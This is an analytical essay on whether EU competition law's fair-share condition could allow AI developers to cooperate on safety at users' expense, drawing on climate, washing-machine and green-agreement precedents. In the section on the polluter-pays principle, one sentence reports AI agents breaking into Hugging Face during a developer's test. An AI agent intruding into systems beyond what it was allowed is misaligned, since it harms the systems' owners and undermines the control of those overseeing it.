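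Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave people's future interests more concrete protection in its climate order of March 2021. The law at issue set emission targets up to 2030 but did not specify later reductions in enough detail. The Court reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited further amount of carbon, and that if it used up most of this by 2030, people would then face drastic restrictions on their freedom. It ordered the legislature to set out the later reductions in more detail.

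Similarly, if dangerous AI models spread freely now, a later government might have to monitor computers and laboratories far more closely than anyone would accept today. A modest delay for users now could spare people those restrictions.

But the order concerned the German state's duties under the German constitution, not an agreement between companies. The people who won the case were already born, and many were young. The Court accepted that the state must also protect the environment for future generations, but held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. Its reasoning therefore mainly supports counting later benefits to today's younger users, which the Commission already allows developers to do.

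### Who should decide for future generations

Article 101(3) requires a fair share for consumers and does not mention future generations. Jan Blockx, a critic of full compensation, acknowledges in Wolters Kluwer's *Should European competition law only care about clean air for Europeans?* that the Treaty imposes this requirement and the Commission has no discretion over it. One solution Blockx considers is to leave benefits such as cleaner air to legislators, perhaps with an exception for more serious problems that affect everyone in the world, such as climate change. An AI catastrophe would fit that exception well, but a court would still have to find a basis for the exception in the Treaty.

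Legislators are also much better placed than four companies that may profit from higher prices to decide how much people should give up for later generations. Legislators can spread the cost across all taxpayers instead of placing it on AI users, and voters can remove them from office.

Supporters of counting future generations could reply that unborn people cannot vote either, so legislators may neglect them too. That is a serious problem, but companies would not necessarily represent them better. A court could instead require the legislature to plan for later years and leave it to decide the details, as the Court did in the German order.

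*Sustainability Benefits and Competition Analysis* (Inderst, 2022) favours a relatively narrow test based on consumer welfare. One proposal in the paper is for legislators to set priorities among sustainability goals and make them concrete and measurable. For AI, legislators might limit the risk that a new model may pose, and developers could cooperate on ways to meet that limit. Developers would then not have to decide for themselves how much today's users owe to people in 2100.

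### Extinction

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the loss would include the deaths of people now alive and the absence of everyone who would otherwise have been born. Today's users clearly benefit from a lower risk of dying. On Jones's baseline estimate, this benefit alone could justify large sacrifices.

The existence of later generations is much harder to treat as a benefit to consumers. If an agreement prevented extinction, a person born in 2080 as a result would not have been worse off without the agreement, because they would never have existed. Philosophers disagree about whether existence can benefit a person, and a competition court is unlikely to settle the question.

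The broader reading of "consumers" does not solve the problem. It treats consumers as a group whose members can change, and one could argue that the group loses everything if it no longer has any members. But if a larger group were a benefit in itself, companies could justify a price rise by showing that their agreement would cause more people to be born and become customers, which would not compensate anyone who paid the higher price. Economists do count the gains of new customers attracted by lower prices, but those customers would have existed anyway.

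Leaving out people who would never exist has the strange consequence that an agreement can get less credit for later customers when it prevents a worse catastrophe. For example, one catastrophe might kill half of humanity and leave later generations poor, while another might kill everyone. On the broader reading, an agreement that prevented the first would benefit later customers, who would otherwise be poor. An agreement that prevented the second would get no credit for later customers, because without it they would never exist.

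The developers can avoid part of this difficulty by relying on what today's users want. Many users, with or without children, may care whether humanity survives. The developers can count what those users would pay to make its survival more likely, even though the future people they have in mind may never exist.

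## Should gains to non-users count in full?

The amount users would pay to protect other people does not include what the protection is worth to those people. In the hypothetical agreement, this omission changes the result only if the protection is worth between 10 and 30 euros a year to each resident. Below that range, the agreement fails even if everyone's gains count, and above it, users recover their own losses. The range is much wider when few users benefit, as in the care-home example.

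### The washing-machine decision

The best precedent for counting everyone's gains is the Commission's decision in CECED, named after the European association of domestic-appliance manufacturers. The Spanish edition of the Official Journal titles it *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (European Commission, 2000). That date is probably a misprint, because the decision cites a regulation published in June 1999, and a table by the EESC (2004), an EU advisory body, dates the approval to January 2000.

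In September 1997, manufacturers with about 90% of the European market agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines. They would drop energy categories E, F and G after 1997, and most of category D after 1999. These machines made up 10 to 11% of sales, but the agreement removed 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995. The Commission found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, but exempted it.

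Buyers recovered the higher purchase price through electricity savings within 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted 12 years on average. The manufacturers also expected to avoid 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide by 2010. At the prices per tonne that the Commission used, the avoided emissions were worth roughly 230 to 360 million euros. The Commission concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs, although it did not show the calculation. It added that these environmental results would give consumers a fair share even if the buyers gained nothing individually.

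Read literally, that sentence lets gains to society replace gains to buyers. But the result is the same if only users' gains count. The share of households with a washing machine ranged from 77% in Sweden to 96% in Spain, so owners would have received at least three-quarters of the benefit from cleaner air, or more than five times their extra cost. The Commission may have meant only that buyers would share in the cleaner air even if their bills did not fall. An AI safety agreement worth seven times what it cost users would pass in the same way even if users received only a third of the benefit, because that third would be 2.3 times their cost.

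The sentence in CECED was also unnecessary to the decision, because savings on electricity already compensated buyers. The Commission has since required full compensation in its 2004 Guidelines. On a strict reading of the Mastercard judgment, an agreement that brought buyers no gain in the harmed market, as the Commission imagined in CECED, would fail. Developers can cite CECED to show that an agreement with an anticompetitive object can still qualify for exemption, but a court is unlikely to treat one sentence as authority for counting non-users.

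Even the finding that buyers gained can be challenged. Maarten Pieter Schinkel, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out to the Commission that the cheapest machines hold down the prices of better ones (Schinkel, 2022, *Response to the public consultation of the “draft revised Horizontal Guidelines”*). If manufacturers withdraw them together, people who would have bought an efficient machine anyway may pay more. The Commission had thought prices for the best machines might fall, because manufacturers would compete harder on other features. A promise to withhold new AI models could likewise keep the older ones expensive.

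### Austria, the Netherlands and the UK

Austria's parliament has moved furthest from requiring full compensation. In 2021 it added a sentence to the national version of the exception that deems consumers to receive a fair share if the benefits "contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". The sentence remains in the text in force since April 2026 (Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Federal Cartel Act 2005* (2026)). The parties need not show that users recover any of their losses. Out-of-market benefits count, according to a paper published by the OECD. The other three conditions of the exception still apply.

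However, the Austrian rule applies only to agreements whose effects stay within Austria, according to Lex Mundi's *Sustainability and Competition Global Practice Guide*. AI developers sell much the same models across Europe, so they could not use the rule even if AI safety counted as an ecological benefit.

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, proposed a wider test in its draft guidelines of January 2021. For agreements that reduce environmental damage, it would count benefits to all citizens, including future generations, and would not require full compensation. Schinkel and Leonard Treuren reported in ProMarket that the ACM justified this on the grounds that buyers' demand for the products "essentially creates the problem" that society has to solve.

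The ACM's 2023 policy rule is more modest in form, describing when the authority will stop investigating rather than what the law allows. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Sustainability and Competition*, it must be plausible that the agreement is necessary for the environmental benefits and that these sufficiently outweigh the harm to competition. Consumers in the relevant market must also receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits, and enough competition must remain. Even then, a customer could sue the parties and the Commission could investigate them.

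The UK's competition authority, the CMA, made an exception for climate change in its 2023 guidance. Normally the customers who pay must receive enough of the benefits to outweigh their own losses. If an agreement helps to combat climate change, the benefits to all UK consumers may count (CMA, *Green Agreements Guidance*). The parties do not have to divide those benefits between the affected market and other markets (Foot Anstey, *New CMA guidance on green agreements*). When the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, announced the approach, she said that affected consumers must be part of the wider group that benefits, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

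None of these rules covers AI safety. The Austrian and Dutch rules cover only environmental benefits, and the UK exception covers only climate change. Stephenson Harwood's *A green light or a cautious approach* notes that the CMA's green guidance also excludes broader social objectives, such as better working conditions. An agreement to cut the energy that data centres use might qualify in all three countries, but an agreement to test for dangerous models would not.

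The table shows what would happen if each authority treated an AI catastrophe as it treats environmental harm. It assumes that the developers' agreement is worth 20 euros a year to each resident, for a total benefit of 9 billion euros. Users receive 3 billion of this benefit, against their loss of 4.5 billion. For simplicity, the table applies the national rules to these EU-wide figures.

| Approach | Gains that count | What users must receive | Result |
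|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2023 Guidelines | Users' own | Full compensation | Fails |
| Austrian Cartel Act | Any that contribute substantially to the goal | No set amount | Passes |
| Dutch policy rule | Everyone's | An appreciable part | ACM stops investigating |
| UK climate exception | All consumers' | Some of the benefit | Passes |

The care-home example would do less well. Its total benefit of 7 billion euros exceeds the loss, but it would save the lives of only 150 of the 150 million users in a year. The Dutch authority might not regard that as an appreciable part, and the CMA might doubt that users as a whole belonged to the group that benefited.

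### The argument that users should pay

The main argument for counting non-users starts from the principle that the polluter should pay, which is part of EU environmental policy under Article 191 TFEU. Applied to the fair-share condition, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who buy a product share responsibility for the harm it does to others.
2. People who share responsibility for a harm may fairly have to pay towards preventing it.
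3. Nobody is entitled to compensation for a cost that they should fairly bear.
4. Buyers can therefore receive a fair share even if they end up worse off, as long as the agreement does more good than harm.

Suppose a driver saves 50 euros a year by using a dirty fuel that does 60 euros of damage to other people's health. Oil companies then agree to sell only clean fuel. If the driver gains nothing from the cleaner air, the agreement fails the test of full compensation. Prohibiting it would save the driver 50 euros but cost other people 60 euros, which is hard to call fair.

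In a submission on the UK's draft guidance, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb proposed allowing necessary and proportionate cooperation to protect the environment whenever it raises prices by less than the social cost it avoids. Customers would not need full compensation, and benefits anywhere in the world would count. Maurits Dolmans, a competition lawyer, had earlier told the CMA that the fair-share condition must take the polluter-pays principle into account (Dolmans). The fuel agreement passes Cleary Gottlieb's test because the price increase of 50 is less than the avoided social cost of 60.

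Supporters also rely on the wording of Article 101(3), which requires a fair share for "consumers" without adding "in the relevant market". That is a good reason to count what users gain outside the market. It is a much weaker reason to count gains to non-users, because the Court of Justice has read "consumers" to mean users, and a person with no connection to the product is not a user in any market. Article 101(3) also refers to competition in "the products in question", which suggests that it was written with the buyers of those products in mind.

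BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, accepts part of the argument. *Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations and Horizontal Guidelines* (2022), BEUC's response to the Commission's draft, supported an exception for global and tangible environmental benefits. Users would have to receive a "material share" of these benefits, but not full compensation. BEUC reasoned that non-users otherwise bear the cost of other people's consumption, contrary to the polluter-pays principle.

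BEUC rejected the ACM's lower standard of an appreciable objective advantage. It pointed out that the judgments the ACM cites for that phrase concern the efficiency condition, not the fair share. This is a serious weakness in the ACM's case, since the UK Supreme Court drew the same distinction when it required full compensation for merchants. BEUC's standard of a material share also has little support in case law, and BEUC did not say how large the share must be. Users' 3 billion out of 9 billion euros would presumably qualify.

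BEUC would not extend the exception to social and economic goals such as better labour conditions, or to purely local environmental effects. It thinks regulation serves non-environmental goals better. But its reasons for the exception also apply to some AI risks. A lower risk of an AI-assisted pandemic is a global benefit that nobody can be excluded from, and non-users bear much of the danger. BEUC said only that its reasoning would not "automatically" hold for other kinds of agreement, so a supporter of AI safety could argue for another exception. It would be harder to show that the benefit was tangible, because nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way they measure carbon dioxide.

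### How well "polluter pays" fits AI users

Drivers fit the first premise well because every litre of dirty fuel they burn adds to pollution. Most people who use AI to draft letters or check code cause no comparable harm.

Misuse is the clearest example. Suppose 1,500 of the 150 million users, or one in 100,000, try to use an assistant for cyberattacks. They cause all the harm, but the agreement also costs every other user 30 euros. An ordinary subscriber is about as responsible for those attacks as the owner of a kitchen knife is for someone else's stabbing. Restricting everyone to stop a few may still be sensible. Airline passengers accept security checks for that reason, but they are not seen as polluters, and the checks mainly protect the passengers themselves.

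Autonomous agents are closer to the fuel example. A company that sends agents onto the internet to collect information creates some risk for strangers even if it means no harm, and the risk grows with use. If developers agreed on stricter limits for such agents, it would be reasonable for the companies that deploy them to bear part of the cost.

Other dangers come from developing AI rather than using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, not acting for a customer. Users help pay for development, so their demand contributes to the problem in the ACM's sense. But investors pay for it too, and a developer might run the same dangerous test with half as many subscribers, whereas half as much driving causes roughly half as much pollution.

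If anyone is the polluter here, it is the developers, and their agreement may reward them. Of the 30 euros that each user loses, 10 come from higher prices, which bring the developers 1.5 billion euros a year. If the joint test costs them 300 million euros, or 2 euros per user, the remaining 1.2 billion is extra profit for reducing a danger that they created. Even on a generous view, the polluter-pays principle would justify leaving only 22 euros of each user's loss uncompensated, 20 for delay and 2 for testing. Users should still receive compensation for the other 8.

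The CMA justifies its climate exception differently. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, its guidance refers to the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change". This reasoning applies more easily to AI because it does not depend on blaming customers. A risk to millions of lives is also exceptional, whoever causes it, although the evidence for its size is much weaker than the evidence for climate change.

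It is hard to know where such exceptions would stop. Rosenboom (2024) suggests that the Commission may have kept to a narrow test partly because it feared that other markets would follow. Makers of medicines, weapons or financial products could also say that their agreements prevent exceptional harm. An exception for AI safety would be an early example of the spread the Commission may have wanted to avoid.

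### Paying without a vote

Even if users should bear some of the cost, elected legislators have a better claim than companies to decide how much, as with future generations. BEUC argues that competition authorities also have no mandate to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, beyond what the law lays down. A government can also soften the effect on people who can least afford it, for example by subsidising a cleaner product, while an authority reviewing a private agreement can do little more than apply the four conditions.

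In ProMarket, Schinkel and Treuren object that when companies withdraw cheap, polluting products, the people who bought them pay more, while richer people who already bought the cleaner ones enjoy the better environment for free. They say an authority that approves this is redistributing wealth from poorer people to richer ones, which they consider a political role.

With AI, the transfer might be mainly from younger people to older ones, who are much less likely to use it. In the care-home example, young users would pay most of the cost of protecting people who are mostly over 80. Many voters might approve, but a competition authority has no obvious way to find out whether they do.

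The method of measuring benefits can also favour some groups. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, supports the CMA's wider test for climate agreements but warns that willingness to pay tends to rise with income. If rich residents would pay 100 euros each for protection and poor residents 10, a simple total gives a rich resident's safety ten times the weight of a poor resident's. Using the same value of a statistical life for everybody avoids this, but is also a political choice.

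Supporters have a good reply to the complaint about voting: non-users never voted to bear the risk. They also cannot opt out of a pandemic, whereas users who object to the agreement can at least cancel their subscriptions. This reply is weaker when the agreement covers most of the market, because users who cancel must then give up the best AI products. It also shows only that non-users deserve protection, which legislators could provide without leaving the terms to the developers.

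The objection about mandates is weaker against the Austrian rule than against the Dutch and UK ones. Austria's parliament changed the law, so elected representatives decided that users could bear the cost. The Dutch and UK authorities made that decision on their own. The European Commission would also be limited by the Treaty, which it cannot amend by issuing guidelines. If EU legislators wanted AI users to pay for everyone's safety, they could require the safety test by law, and the fair-share condition would not arise.

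### Safety as a cover for weaker competition

A wider test would also make it easier for companies to present an ordinary restriction as a public service. Schinkel and Treuren expect companies that may coordinate to offer the smallest benefit for the largest price increase they can get away with. The more gains an authority counts, the less safety it can demand for a given price increase. If everyone's gains counted, the four developers could offer a third as much safety for the same increase.

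In 2021, the Commission found that car manufacturers had restricted competition on systems for cleaning exhaust gases. *Antitrust's Environmental Footprint* (Marco Colino, 2024) argues that action against cartels that hold back green innovation can itself benefit the environment. AI developers could restrict competition in a similar way by agreeing on an easy safety test and no longer competing on safety.

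*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on AI policy, supports some cooperation between laboratories but warns against using it as cover for practices that harm consumers. It cites a US case in which engineers argued that price competition was unsafe. The Supreme Court called their argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law.

Schinkel's objection goes beyond bad faith. In Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare*, two companies first choose how much to invest in sustainability and then how much to produce. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product, so the price of the first company's product is:

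p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Here v₁ is the product's level of sustainability, q₁ and q₂ are the quantities that the two companies sell, and a is a constant. The closer γ is to 1, the more easily customers switch between the products. Reaching level v costs a company rv²/2, so each improvement costs more than the one before.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one case, with γ = 0.5, r = 1 and unit production costs that do not depend on sustainability. Competition is set at 100. Consumer surplus is the most customers would have paid minus what they do pay.

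| What the companies coordinate | Sustainability | Output | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sustainability only | 63 | 84 | 71 | 112 |
| Output only | 134 | 96 | 91 | 79 |

When the companies coordinate on sustainability, they provide 37% less of it. A competing company improves its product both to charge existing customers more and to attract some of its rival's. Coordination removes the second reason because the customers one company gains are customers the other loses. The agreement makes the companies richer and their customers worse off for every set of values the model allows.

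Coordinating on output has the opposite effect on sustainability, because the companies then compete harder through better products. In this example it also lowers their profits, so they would not agree to it. Schinkel and colleagues show that whenever an output agreement between the two companies benefits consumers, it is unprofitable for the companies.

The result is a strong warning about safety features that customers notice and value, such as an assistant not deleting their files, because developers already have a reason to compete on those. It applies less to protection from a pandemic, because few customers would switch to another assistant to get it. Dolmans (2021), in *Sustainability agreements and antitrust*, disputes models of this kind on similar grounds. He argues that they assume consumers will pay whatever it takes to prevent the damage and that regulation works fully, whereas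 many people do not grasp a danger until it affects them.

Schinkel and Treuren answer that companies, whether they compete or cooperate, have no reason to provide a benefit that customers will not pay for. That is true unless each company gains from its rivals' efforts. Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* uses such spillovers to reconcile the two sides of the debate, and Schinkel accepts that they could justify an agreement in exceptional cases.

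AI may be one of the exceptions. A serious accident at one developer could lead governments to restrict all of them. Suppose a safeguard costs each of the four developers 100 million euros, and each adoption reduces every developer's expected losses from such restrictions by 40 million. A developer that adopts it alone spends 100 million to save 40 million, so none does. If all four agree to adopt it, each spends 100 million and saves 160 million, so the agreement produces safety that competition would not.

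Schinkel doubts that many real cases look like this, and wants companies that claim to be in one to show precisely what stops them from acting alone. AI developers might do so with internal records of safeguards they designed and then dropped because rivals would not adopt them. In the example, developers also have a reason to pay for the safeguard themselves, because each has a net gain of 60 million euros without raising prices. The spillover therefore does not explain why users should pay more.
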